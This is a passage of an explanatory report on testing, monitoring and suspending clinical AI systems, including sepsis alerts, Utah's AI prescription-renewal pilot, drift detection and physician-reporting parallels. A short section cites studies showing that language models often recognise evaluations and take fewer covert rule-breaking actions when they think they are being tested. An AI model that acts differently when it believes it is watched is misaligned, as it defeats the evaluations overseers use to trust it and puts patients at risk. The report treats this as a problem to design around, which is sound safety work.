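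A hospital can instead grant a general model several narrow privileges, just as it grants Dr. Petrie separate ones for aneurysm repair and carotid surgery. It might let the model summarise old records and draft discharge letters for a doctor to approve, but forbid it to recommend doses. To enforce these limits, the hospital would have to replace the open text box with separate functions or block other requests, because a tired doctor at 3 a.m. will otherwise ask about doses.

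Narrow privileges give up some of the benefit of a general model, which may be most useful for questions nobody anticipated. McCoy also warns that holding AI to a standard of perfection could limit its usefulness, since human clinicians regularly make errors too. A hospital could reasonably allow open questions when a wrong answer would do little harm and the doctor can check it quickly, such as where to find a passage in a wound care guideline. When a wrong answer could kill, as with doses or triage, the hospital should test each use separately before allowing it.

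## Testing an AI system during its first months in use

The privilege form for ED-Sort, the hypothetical triage system, allows 90 days of focused evaluation (FPPE). Dr. Petrie's colleagues can review her work only by letting her treat patients, but a hospital can also run software on old cases, and on live ones without anyone seeing the output, so it can learn a good deal before any patient depends on the system.

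The evaluation then has five stages. For a sepsis alert at a large hospital, an illustrative plan might be:

| Stage | Who settles the right answer | Cases | The stage ends when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old records | Two doctors who read charts without seeing the alert's scores; a third settles disagreements | 2,000 admissions | The hospital knows the misses and false alarms in each main patient group |
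| Silent trial | The same doctors, after patients leave | Enough admissions to include 60 sepsis cases | Results match the first test and every data feed has worked for a month |
| Every case reviewed | An independent reviewer | 300 alerts, plus every sepsis case the alert missed | Reviewers have checked all of them, or a serious failure stops the stage |
| Sampled review | An independent reviewer | A tenth of alerts, some patients without alerts, all incident reports | Six months pass within the agreed limits |
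| Decision | The AI committee and medical staff recommend; the board decides | All of the above | The hospital keeps, narrows, retests or removes the alert |

### Testing on the hospital's own records

In a retrospective test, the hospital runs the system on past admissions and compares its output with what happened to the patients. Suppose the vendor claims that its alert catches 80% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity). The hospital's doctors read 2,000 past charts and find 80 cases of sepsis. The alert catches 52 of them, or 65%.

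Chance could explain some of the gap. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, is about 54% to 75%. The vendor's 80% is above this range, so the claim does not hold at this hospital, though it may be true where the vendor measured it.

The alert also does not fire for 90% of the 1,920 patients without sepsis, a measure called specificity. It still raises 192 false alarms, so only 52 of its 244 alerts (21%) are correct. Overall accuracy would hide this problem. The alert is correct for 89% of admissions, while software that never fired would be correct for 96%.

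The hospital should also look at groups of patients separately. Suppose 20 of the 80 sepsis patients had just had surgery, and the alert caught 8 of them, or 40%, with an interval of 22% to 61%. That means it caught 44 of the other 60, or 73%, with an interval of 61% to 83%, so the vendor's claim could still be true for medical patients. The hospital needs to choose its groups before it sees the results, because if it compares enough groups afterwards, one will probably look bad by chance.

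The precision of these figures depends on the number of sepsis cases, not the number of admissions. Measuring a sensitivity of about 80% to within ten percentage points takes about 62 cases, and measuring it to within five points takes about 246. If 4% of patients develop sepsis, a hospital would need 1,550 admissions to see 62 cases and 6,150 to see 246. Ruth Hale's hospital has perhaps five cases of postoperative sepsis a year, so it would need four years of records to collect 20.

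Someone also has to decide which patients really had sepsis. Billing codes are easy to use, but coders choose them for payment and can miss cases. Doctors reading charts do better, but they often disagree about sepsis, so the hospital should record how often its two readers agreed. Counting every patient whose doctor started treatment for sepsis is worse, because software that reads medication orders could then "predict" sepsis from the doctor's own decision to treat it.

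### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known local test of a medical AI system had results much like those of the invented test. Epic had already supplied its sepsis model to hundreds of US hospitals when Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), which compared the model's scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays.

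At the threshold the Michigan team studied, the model caught 33% of the sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709. It flagged 18% of all patients, and only 12% of those it flagged had sepsis. The team found a 0.63 chance that the model would score a patient with sepsis higher than one without, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1.

The model flagged 183 sepsis patients whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time, or 7% of the sepsis cases. This figure matters more to a hospital than sensitivity does, because an alert about a patient already on antibiotics adds little.

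Epic objected that the researchers had left out the tuning that hospitals were supposed to do before using the model. That is a fair point about the threshold, but a hospital has to test a model to tune it well. Moving the threshold also does not change the 0.63, which summarises performance across all thresholds.

When Epic revised the model in 2022, STAT News reported that the company had changed its definition of when sepsis begins and now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients. Each hospital that does so effectively has its own version, so results from Michigan or a neighbouring hospital cannot replace a local test.

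Later studies of the original model had mixed results. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024) examined 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations and found that the model scored 0.62. Without predictions made after doctors had recognised the illness, the score fell to 0.47, no better than chance. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) had a more encouraging result in a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. They sent the alert to both the doctors and a pharmacist, and the median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. The trial was small and took place in one emergency department, but it suggests that even a weak model can help if its alerts reach people who act on them quickly.

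### The silent trial

Running the system on current patients in a silent trial finds problems that old records can hide. An archived blood result may carry the time when the nurse drew the sample, so in a retrospective test the alert could use a 2 p.m. result that the laboratory did not release until 3:30. A data feed may also fail at night, or the laboratory may switch to different units.

The trial should run until it includes enough sepsis cases, which might take a few weeks at a large hospital and several months at a small one. After the patients have gone home, the same doctors read their charts without seeing the scores. If the alert catches far fewer cases than it did on the old records, either the connection to the hospital's systems is faulty or the patients have changed, and the hospital should find out which before continuing.

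A doctor watching the silent scores might see a patient's score rise sharply while the ward seems unaware. Calling the ward would spoil the trial, but the patient could die if the doctor says nothing. Hospitals can avoid most of this problem by keeping the scores hidden from everyone until after discharge. That is defensible while the alert is unproven, because patients receive the same care as they would without it.

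Silent trials work less well for agents. If an agent proposes a blood test, its next step depends on the result, but in a silent trial nobody acts on the agent's proposals. The hospital can score the agent's first proposed action, but it can score later ones only if the staff happen to do the same thing.

### Reviewing every case

Next, staff see the output and act on it, and a reviewer checks every case. This stage is closest to proctoring a surgeon. With ED-Sort, the triage nurse should choose an urgency level before seeing the system's suggestion, since otherwise the review would partly measure how willing nurses are to agree with it. An emergency doctor could read the charts a few days later, without knowing which level came from the nurse and which from the software. The vendor's employees should not review the cases.

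The number of cases to review depends on how rare an error the hospital wants to rule out. Suppose reviewers find no serious error in 300 cases. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, the hospital can therefore rule out rates above about 1%. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean cases, which statisticians call the rule of three. That gives about 10% for 30 clean cases and 0.1% for 3,000.

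If ED-Sort sees 40 patients a day, it will see 3,600 over the 90 days. If the hospital stopped reviewing after 300 clean cases, the serious error rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean about 33 serious errors among the remaining 3,300 patients. The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they miss half, 300 clean cases only rule out rates above 2%.

By the same arithmetic, eight clean operations by Dr. Petrie would be compatible with a serious error in almost a third of her cases. Proctoring surgeons is still useful because an experienced colleague can see how they handle tissue, plan the next step and react to bleeding. Reviewers of ED-Sort mostly see its inputs and outputs, so they have to rely more on counting errors.

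Reviewers also get bored, and after 200 correct answers in a row, a doctor may approve the next one without reading it. The hospital can check for this by adding charts with known mistakes to the review queue, where they cannot affect a patient, and counting how many of the mistakes reviewers find.

A successful alert can also look like a mistake. If a nurse responds to a page and the patient gets antibiotics early, the illness may never meet the definition of sepsis, in which case the reviewer will record a false alarm. The false alarm rate at this stage is therefore not directly comparable with the rate from the silent trial.

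### Testing staff and software together

A sepsis alert helps a patient only if someone acts on it. In the worked example, the alert caught 52 of 80 cases, a sensitivity of 65%. Suppose staff respond promptly to 70% of those alerts, which is about 36 patients, and doctors had already begun treating 20 of those 36. The alert then made a difference to 16 patients, or 20% of the sepsis cases. The hospital needs to know this second percentage, which it cannot find by testing the software alone.

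*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios and decided what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever source they liked. The models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when tested alone, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. A hospital that tested only the models would have expected a far better result than people got. The models were from 2024 and the participants were not clinicians, so the size of the gap may not apply to today's hospital software.

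In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only conventional resources, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave AI suggestions on six cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. One group received only correct suggestions and averaged 85%. The other received deliberately wrong suggestions in three cases and averaged 73%. Keeping a doctor in charge does not reliably remove the software's errors, so the test has to include cases where the software is wrong.

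A hospital could test the combination by switching the alert on in some wards before others, in a random order, and comparing the time to antibiotics. Few hospitals have enough patients to measure an effect on deaths.

### Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewal

The closest real example of proctoring an AI system is a pilot that the state of Utah began in January 2026, in which software from the company Doctronic decides whether to renew a patient's existing prescription. Utah officials waived state requirements that would have prevented this, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

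The patient proves their identity and photographs the label on their medicine. The software checks a national prescription database, asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illness, and either approves 30, 60 or 90 days' supply or passes the case to a doctor. It covers about 190 drugs, excludes controlled substances, and cannot change a dose or start a new drug.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets three stages of review for the AI system's prescription renewals. Doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. They review renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and then 5% to 10% of all renewals each month. Fortune (2026) and Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug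 prescriptions* (2026) reported a stricter rule of 250 cases in each drug class. The drug list has at least nine classes, so that rule would require doctors to review more than 2,000 cases, but the signed agreement requires review before the pharmacy for only 250 patients in total.

By the rule of three, if 250 patients had no serious errors, the rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%. One of Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year, and a 1.2% rate would mean 240 serious errors among 20,000 patients. The 250 patients also average only slightly more than one per drug. Errors with some drugs on the list, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, are much more dangerous than errors with a vitamin. If only ten of the patients took blood thinners and their reviews showed no errors, the error rate for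 those drugs could still be about a quarter.

The evidence Doctronic submitted beforehand was about a different task. Its founders and colleagues had compared the software with doctors in 500 urgent-care video consultations. The software and the doctors reached the same leading diagnosis in 81% of cases and had matching treatment plans in 99.2%. Deciding whether someone should stay on a drug they have taken for three years requires other information, such as recent blood tests.

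In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the other 9%, they wanted more information. A second doctor reviewed those cases, and at least one of the two doctors approved 97% of all the recommended renewals. When the software referred a case to a doctor, the doctor agreed that the referral was necessary 69% of the time and otherwise thought it overcautious. The sample was small, and the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months.

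These figures are encouraging but weaker evidence than they look. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each renewal from the information the software had collected. If a patient forgot to mention failing kidneys and the software did not ask, the software and the reviewer could both approve the renewal, and the case would count as agreement. Each renewal had two chances to pass under the 97% figure, so that figure could not be lower than the 91%.

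Doctronic's co-chief executive Adam Oskowitz also told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals. A version that approves more needs a new round of full review, because the existing results came from the cautious version. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state as calling the overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and saying it is in no hurry to reduce it.

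The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents about three months into the pilot. Outside testers who tried to misuse the software found potential weaknesses, but the state thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot was helping patients.

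The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgment because patients can otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day because a doctor was still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). That is a good answer about the first phase, but it does not address the board's objection to the later phases.

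The American College of Physicians accepted that the pilot was proceeding in stages but argued that agreement rates alone cannot show that the software is safe to use independently. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Stanford law professor Michelle Mello pointed out that there was little evidence before launch and no plan at that time for an independent evaluation. She also found the contract unclear about who would be accountable for injuries, and warned that the company could later make significant changes to the software with less scrutiny.

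Doctors mostly oppose letting AI systems prescribe without their approval. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 US prescribers and found that 23.5% supported it for low-risk refills in patients without complex conditions. Support was 5% or less for new prescriptions and high-risk refills. The researchers recruited through email lists, so the sample may not represent prescribers generally. They argue that the software must stop and call a clinician when its confidence is low. They also argue that its confidence must be calibrated, meaning that it is right about 95% of the time when it reports 95% confidence. A reviewer can test this by grouping cases by reported confidence and counting the errors in each group.

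Utah has responded to some of the criticism. In *Healthcare AI*, its slides for a discussion with the medical board, officials reported that they had started an independent evaluation, removed one drug from the list and strengthened the requirements for access to patients' records. Mello is on the state's advisory group for healthcare AI. Officials also claimed that reviewers agree with the software as often as they agree with one another. This is a better comparison than a raw agreement rate, but two doctors working from the same incomplete information can agree and still be wrong.

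Utah is expanding the programme before the first pilot has finished. A second company, Legion Health, has a similar staged pilot for mental health drugs, starting with review of the first 250 requests. In October, the state added three more pilots, including one for initial acne prescriptions (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). It also brought in outside evaluators that month (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026).

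### Reviewing a sample

Full review costs too much to continue indefinitely, so a hospital eventually checks only a sample. A small sample can take months to include a rare error. Suppose software handles 2,000 renewals a month and makes a serious error in one of every 500, or four a month. Each month, a 5% sample has about a 19% chance of including at least one of those errors, and a 10% sample about 34%. Over six months, the 5% sample has about a 71% chance of including at least one of the 24 errors.

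Reviewers should therefore check a random sample, which gives a fair estimate of the error rate, as well as every case in certain risky categories. Zabolotnii and colleagues recommend putting extra checks where an error would do most harm. For renewals, the risky categories might include all blood thinners, all patients over 80 and every case a pharmacist questions. If the hospital reports one combined error rate, it must adjust for the extra risky cases, or the software will look worse than it is.

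The sample must also include cases where the software did nothing. A hospital that reviews only the patients flagged by a sepsis alert can count the false alarms but not the missed cases. In the worked example, 28 of the 1,756 patients without an alert had sepsis, so a reviewer who read a tenth of their charts would expect to find about three missed cases. Searching the records for patients who went to intensive care without an alert is much quicker, but it overlooks milder cases.

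### Why test results may not carry over

*A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 223 studies and found that they relied mainly on benchmarks and controlled settings. *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) graded the evidence for 29 agents. Twenty had no peer-reviewed evaluation, and none had been tested in a prospective study of its effect on clinical work.

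Local tests have weaknesses too. Staff who know someone is watching may respond to alerts more quickly than they will a year later. The patient population also changes. Xu, Ko and Kvedar cite an extreme example of drift, a 43% rise in the Epic sepsis model's alerts across 24 hospitals within three weeks of the first COVID-19 case.

Language models and agents raise a further problem because they may recognise a test, unlike a simple sepsis score, which only does arithmetic on vital signs and lab results. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models a mix of test questions and real conversations. The best model scored 0.83 at telling them apart, compared with 0.5 for random guessing and a human baseline of 0.92. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research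 and OpenAI, found that models took fewer covert, rule-breaking actions when they recognised that they were being evaluated. These experiments did not use hospital software, so it is unclear how large the effect would be in a clinic.

A hospital testing a language model should avoid obvious clues that it is being tested, such as patients named "Test", multiple-choice questions and unusually tidy records. A silent trial is the best protection because it uses real cases, though an agent might still detect that its orders have no effect. The hospital should compare the model's behaviour before and after launch, including how often it refuses, hands over to a doctor or agrees with a doctor who is wrong. A sudden change would be reason to distrust the earlier results.

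### Making the decision

The hospital should write down what counts as a pass before it tests anything. Doctronic's agreement with Utah names several measures, including how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no pass mark for any of them. Utah can cancel the pilot at any time, but it will have to decide what is good enough after seeing the results, when stopping would disappoint the company and the patients who use the service.

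The sepsis alert in the worked example did not perform as well as the vendor claimed. The hospital could reject it, use it only for medical patients (where it caught 44 of 60 cases), or lower its threshold. Suppose that with a lower threshold the alert catches 64 of the 80 cases, the 80% the vendor promised, but its specificity falls to 80%. False alarms would double to 384, and only 14% of alerts would be right. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long a nurse takes to check a patient and what else the nurse would be doing.

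A hospital that chooses the new threshold because it works well on those 2,000 records needs to test it on other records, since the choice may partly fit chance features of the first set. The hospital should repeat the retrospective test and the silent trial before staff see the new alerts, and do the same if the vendor changes the software or the hospital extends the alert to another group of patients.

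## Monitoring, suspending and reporting an AI system

Suppose a large hospital's board approves the sepsis alert at its original setting, which caught 65% of cases in testing. At this point, a surgeon would move into ongoing evaluation (OPPE), and her department would review her figures at least once a year. The alert needs closer monitoring, because a change to the laboratory's software can make its scores unreliable on every ward overnight. The record system already logs every score, but the log doesn't show which patients had sepsis, so someone still has to read charts.

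### Measures, readers and triggers

Stanford Health Care has a written plan for this, which Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*. For each system, the plan specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act on a change and what they should do. It covers whether the system is running properly, whether it is still accurate, and whether it still benefits patients and staff. A plan for the sepsis alert might look like this:

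| Measure | Where it comes from | Who reads it, and how often | What sends the alert back to focused evaluation (FPPE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed events | Chart review, including patients who had no alert | Sepsis doctor and data analyst, monthly | The cumulative chart reaches its limit |
| False alarms | Chart review of a sample of alerts | Sepsis doctor and data analyst, monthly | A month outside the control limits |
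| Overrides | Staff responses in the record system | Nurse manager, monthly | A month outside the limits in either direction |
| Subgroup gaps | Misses by ward, age, sex, race and language | AI committee, quarterly | A gap larger than the committee allowed beforehand |
| Harm reports | Incident reports, complaints, intensive care transfers without an alert | Patient safety officer, within a day | One serious case |
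| Missing or late data | Automatic counts | IT staff, daily | A failed feed, or delays beyond the agreed limit |
| Software version | Logged with every score | IT staff, at every change | Any change |

Several people have to read these figures together. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) reports that some organisations assign each model to a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. If the figures shift, the clinician might recognise the effect of a bad flu season, and the IT professional might know that the laboratory changed its units.

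Voluntary guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI bases how often a tool is monitored on how close it is to patient care, according to Palmieri and colleagues. The case-review meetings proposed to the American Medical Association, as often as weekly, would take a lot of doctors' time. With 1,000 admissions a month, this alert would fire for about 120 patients, and reviewing each case for 15 minutes would take 30 hours a month. The reviews would also leave out patients the alert missed.

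Waiting for staff to complain doesn't solve this problem. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that staff typically report few incidents involving medical devices. It suggests that radiologists re-read a random sample of the X-rays the software passed as normal, similar to the sampled review of patients without sepsis alerts.

### Why a low override rate can be bad news

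The hospital also has an image reader that marks suspected brain bleeds on scans. It marks 200 scans a month, and radiologists normally override 20% of the marks because they see no bleed. The monthly rate will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points. A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, sets limits three standard deviations either side of the usual rate, here at 11.5% and 28.5%. If radiologists override 30% of the marks one month, the hospital should review the system. A new scanner might be producing images that the software misreads.

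A fall to 8% is also outside the limits, and is easier to mistake for success. The software may have improved, but if nobody has updated it, it is more likely that radiologists have stopped checking its findings. If it still marks 40 healthy scans a month and radiologists now reject only 16 of them, the other 24 patients have a false finding in their records.

The hospital can find out which explanation is right by having a second radiologist read 50 of the accepted scans without seeing the software's marks. If radiologists are accepting 24 false marks among 184, the second reader should find six or seven in the sample. Response times also help, since a radiologist who accepts a mark two seconds after opening the scan has probably not looked at the scan.

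Alerts that fire too often can produce the opposite pattern, with staff dismissing everything. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes tools that became background noise this way, and recommends tracking the time to action as well as overrides. A hospital that only compares its override rate with last year's will miss both problems.

### Finding a slow decline

The hospital has about 40 true sepsis cases a month, and its alert, with a sensitivity of 65%, should miss 14 of them. The standard deviation of the monthly sensitivity is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 40), or 7.5 points, so the lower three-sigma limit is about 42%. If the true sensitivity falls to 50%, each month has only a 13% chance of falling below that limit, so the hospital would take between seven and eight months on average to detect the drop.

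A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, finds the change sooner because it adds up small excesses over time. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) credits the method to Page, who proposed it in 1954, and gives the formula. Applied to missed cases, it is:

new total = old total + this month's misses − expected misses − allowance

If the result is below zero, the hospital resets it to zero. The allowance stops ordinary bad luck from accumulating, and a common choice is half the change the hospital wants to detect. A fall from 65% to 50% raises the expected misses from 14 to 20, so the allowance is 3, and the total changes each month by the number of misses minus 17. Suppose the hospital sets the alarm at 9, and the alert begins to deteriorate in March:

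| Month | Misses out of 40 | Sensitivity | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 13 | 67.5% | 0 |
| February | 16 | 60% | 0 |
| March | 19 | 52.5% | 2 |
| April | 21 | 47.5% | 6 |
| May | 20 | 50% | 9: alarm |

No month in the table comes close to the 24 misses that would trigger the monthly chart. The cumulative chart takes about three and a half months on average to detect a fall of this size, less than half as long as the monthly chart. False alarms are similarly rare on both charts, at about one every 75 to 90 years if performance stayed steady.

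The hospital could choose a more sensitive setting. With the alarm at 6, the average delay falls to about two and a half months, and a false alarm comes roughly every 13 years. *KAISEN* (2026), a benchmark for auditing fairness between groups of patients, tested three alarm thresholds and deliberately recommends none as a default. The right choice depends on how much harm a delay does and how much work a false alarm makes. It also depends on the hospital's own patients, because a threshold tuned on one population can behave differently on another. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) used this kind of chart to track sensitivity and found few false alarms and short delays, but the changes in performance were simulated.

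A yearly review is much slower. If the alert's sensitivity falls to 50% at the beginning of March, it misses six extra patients a month. The cumulative chart above signals after about 18 extra misses, and a review at the end of December detects the fall after about 60. A yearly review may miss a fall late in the year altogether. If sensitivity fell to 50% in October, the figure for the whole year would be about 61%, above the three-sigma limit of 58.5% for 480 cases, so the alert would pass while catching only half of the hospital's current cases.

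With these settings, the chart needs about 140 true cases on average to detect the fall. Ruth Hale's small hospital sees about five postoperative cases a year, so detection would take about 28 years. The hospital would have to pool results with others that use the same version, or investigate every missed case individually.

### Drift in live hospital systems

The best recent evidence on drift in hospitals comes from *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026), which followed four AI systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after launch. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during that time. One system, a sepsis alert used in the emergency department and on the wards, had a 0.80 chance in validation of scoring a patient with sepsis higher than one without. This was still 0.79 in the first six months, but fell to 0.75 afterwards.

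The alert's calibration deteriorated sooner. Kopanitsa measured a calibration slope of 0.99 in validation, 0.86 in the first six months and 0.69 later. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means high predictions are too high and low ones too low. An alert fires when predicted risk passes a threshold, so poor calibration changes how many patients trigger it even if the model still ranks them fairly well by risk.

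Changes in the patients explained little of this decline. Calibration was worse when more of the model's inputs were missing or late, especially recent vital signs and laboratory results. The hospital could count missing inputs immediately, but it needed 3 to 14 days to learn who had sepsis, and up to eight weeks to confirm the diagnoses for another system. Overrides had no clear association with the decline in either of the two systems that logged them. The study covers one organisation and shows only associations, but it is a good reason for IT staff to check data feeds daily.

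Changes in patients mattered more for an algorithm that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to find people at high risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025), Kolla, Linn and colleagues examined its scores for more than five million veterans a year. At the threshold that flags the riskiest tenth, the share of flagged patients who were later hospitalised or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3% between the 2016 and 2020 scores, which meant 18,288 more false positives. They found no significant drift before the pandemic.

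The algorithm caught about 48% of these patients in both years, so it had hardly become worse at finding them. Hospitalisations and deaths had fallen from 3.8% to 3.0% of veterans, and that change alone would reduce the 18.3% to about 14.4%, nearly the whole decline. A hospital that sees such a fall should therefore check whether the illness has become rarer before it concludes that the software has got worse. It might still raise the threshold, because staff would be following up more people who do not need it.

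The hospital also has to calculate the model's performance the same way every time. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 31,951 hospital stays. Its performance was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, and 0.62 when they counted every score separately. If an analyst switched from the first method to the second, the chart would show a large drop even if the model was working as well as before.

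Many hospitals have done much less than this. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*. A chief medical informatics officer at a major academic hospital recalled that about five years earlier nobody was monitoring anything, so the hospital began by checking models once a year. Another interviewee described a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months until a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. Interviewees knew that models deteriorate, but nearly all the failures they described were discovered by chance.

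Owens and colleagues suspect that some of this ignorance is strategic, because courts do not always hold institutions liable for harm they say they never knew about. The constructive knowledge rule from Johnson's case would weaken that defence if a court applied it to software.

Monitoring a language model or an agent is harder, because there may be no single outcome to compare with its output. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes an agent inside the electronic health record whose developers combined clinicians' live feedback with technical monitoring, controlled experiments and cost tracking. It warns against relying on later audits or complaints. For AI that reads medical images, Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) proposes running several other models on the same scan. Disagreement between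 them signals uncertainty before anyone has confirmed the diagnosis, but this method misses errors that all the models share.

### Going back to focused testing

When a trigger goes off, the hospital should investigate before it retrains the model. The cause may be a broken data feed, a rarer illness or a change in ward practice, and retraining fixes none of these. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting two thresholds in advance, one for a warning and one for stopping. In the sepsis example, a total of 6 on the cumulative chart could prompt a check of the data feeds and missed cases, and a total of 9 could return the alert to full review of every case.

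Any new software version should also trigger new testing, even if the vendor calls the change minor. After Epic updated its sepsis model, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the new version at each participating site using live data collected immediately after launch.

A hospital can do the first round of this testing with little work by keeping a fixed set of old cases with agreed answers and running every new version on them. *AEGIS*, a system for controlling updates to medical AI, does this with a "golden dataset". In its sepsis test, it rejects a version whose sensitivity falls below 65%. A version that passes still needs a silent trial. Running the fixed set between updates may also give the hospital some warning if a vendor changes a language model on its own servers without telling anyone, because the model's answers to the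 old cases may change.

### Switching a system off

The hospital needs to decide beforehand who can stop the alert. One workable arrangement is to let a charge nurse switch it off for a ward and an on-call manager switch it off for the whole hospital at any hour. Restarting it should require the AI committee's agreement. In its guidance on oversight, the Digital Medicine Society recommends naming a steward for each model and having a plan to pause it, recalibrate it and, if necessary, retire it.

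If the software runs on the vendor's servers, the hospital cannot stop it directly. The hospital can stop the record system from showing the scores and sending pages, and should test this control before launch. If the software is an agent, the hospital must also cancel the agent's access to the record system, since hiding its messages would not stop it from placing orders.

Switching the alert off can harm patients too. In the earlier worked example, the alert helped 20% of sepsis patients, or eight of the 40 each month. If its sensitivity fell from 65% to 50%, it might still help about six. Those six would be worse off with nothing in its place, so the hospital needs a fallback. Nurses could check every patient for signs of sepsis once a shift. With 170 patients, three shifts and two minutes per check, that takes 17 hours of nursing time a day. The hospital might limit these checks to the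 wards with the most missed cases, or go back to the previous version of the software.

The hospital may also no longer have a fallback. If it cut a triage nurse after introducing ED-Sort, it cannot return to its old procedure at short notice. Staff who have relied on a tool for two years may be slower without it. The hospital can check whether its fallback still works by switching the system off for a planned shift every few months, with extra staff present.

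A doctor has far more protection from suspension than an AI system does. According to training material from the Health Care Compliance Association, a hospital can suspend a doctor's privileges immediately, but the doctor can request a hearing if the suspension lasts longer than 14 days. A doctor has a career and a reputation to lose and may know facts that the hospital doesn't. Neither is true of an AI system, so the hospital can suspend it on suspicion and investigate afterwards.

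The vendor's interests come from its contract, which may require notice, a minimum payment or a chance to fix a fault before the hospital cancels. These terms need not delay a suspension if the hospital treats stopping the software as separate from ending the contract. It could stop using the alert tonight, still owe next month's fee, and settle any dispute over payment later. A well-written contract would state that a suspension for safety reasons is not a breach, and would require the vendor to preserve the logs and keep the previous version available.

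### How hospitals report doctors, and how they avoid it

A hospital must report to the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB) any professional review that adversely affects a doctor's privileges for more than 30 days. It must also report a doctor who gives up privileges while under investigation, or in return for the hospital not investigating. The hospital sends a copy of each report to the state medical board.

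Hospitals have reported doctors far less often than Congress and the profession expected. In *Hospitals Drop the Ball on Physician Oversight*, a 2009 study for the consumer group Public Citizen, Alan Levine and Sidney Wolfe found that hospitals made an average of 650 reports a year, or about one per hospital every nine years. The government had predicted 5,000 a year and the industry 10,000. By the end of 2007, 2,845 of 5,823 hospitals (49%) had never reported a doctor.

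An earlier count by HHS OIG, the health department's inspector general, found that about 75% of hospitals had reported nobody between September 1990 and the end of 1993. Gothamist's *She felt ‘like a human septic tank.’* (2023) put the figure at roughly 45%. The improvement is smaller than it looks because these are counts of hospitals that have never reported anyone, so the share should fall as years go by. It fell only about four points in the 16 years after 2007. It is unlikely that so many hospitals had nobody to report, though this may be true of some small ones.

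A common way for hospitals to avoid reporting a suspension is to keep it to 30 days or less. Gothamist reported the example of Thomas Byrne, an obstetrician who had lost his New York licence in 1991. In 2004, an Oklahoma hospital suspended his privileges and opened an investigation, then told him that it had resolved the matter within 30 days, so there was "no reportable event". At another Oklahoma hospital, the medical director had him give up one type of hysterectomy "voluntarily" after a patient was injured, and the hospital did not have to report that either.

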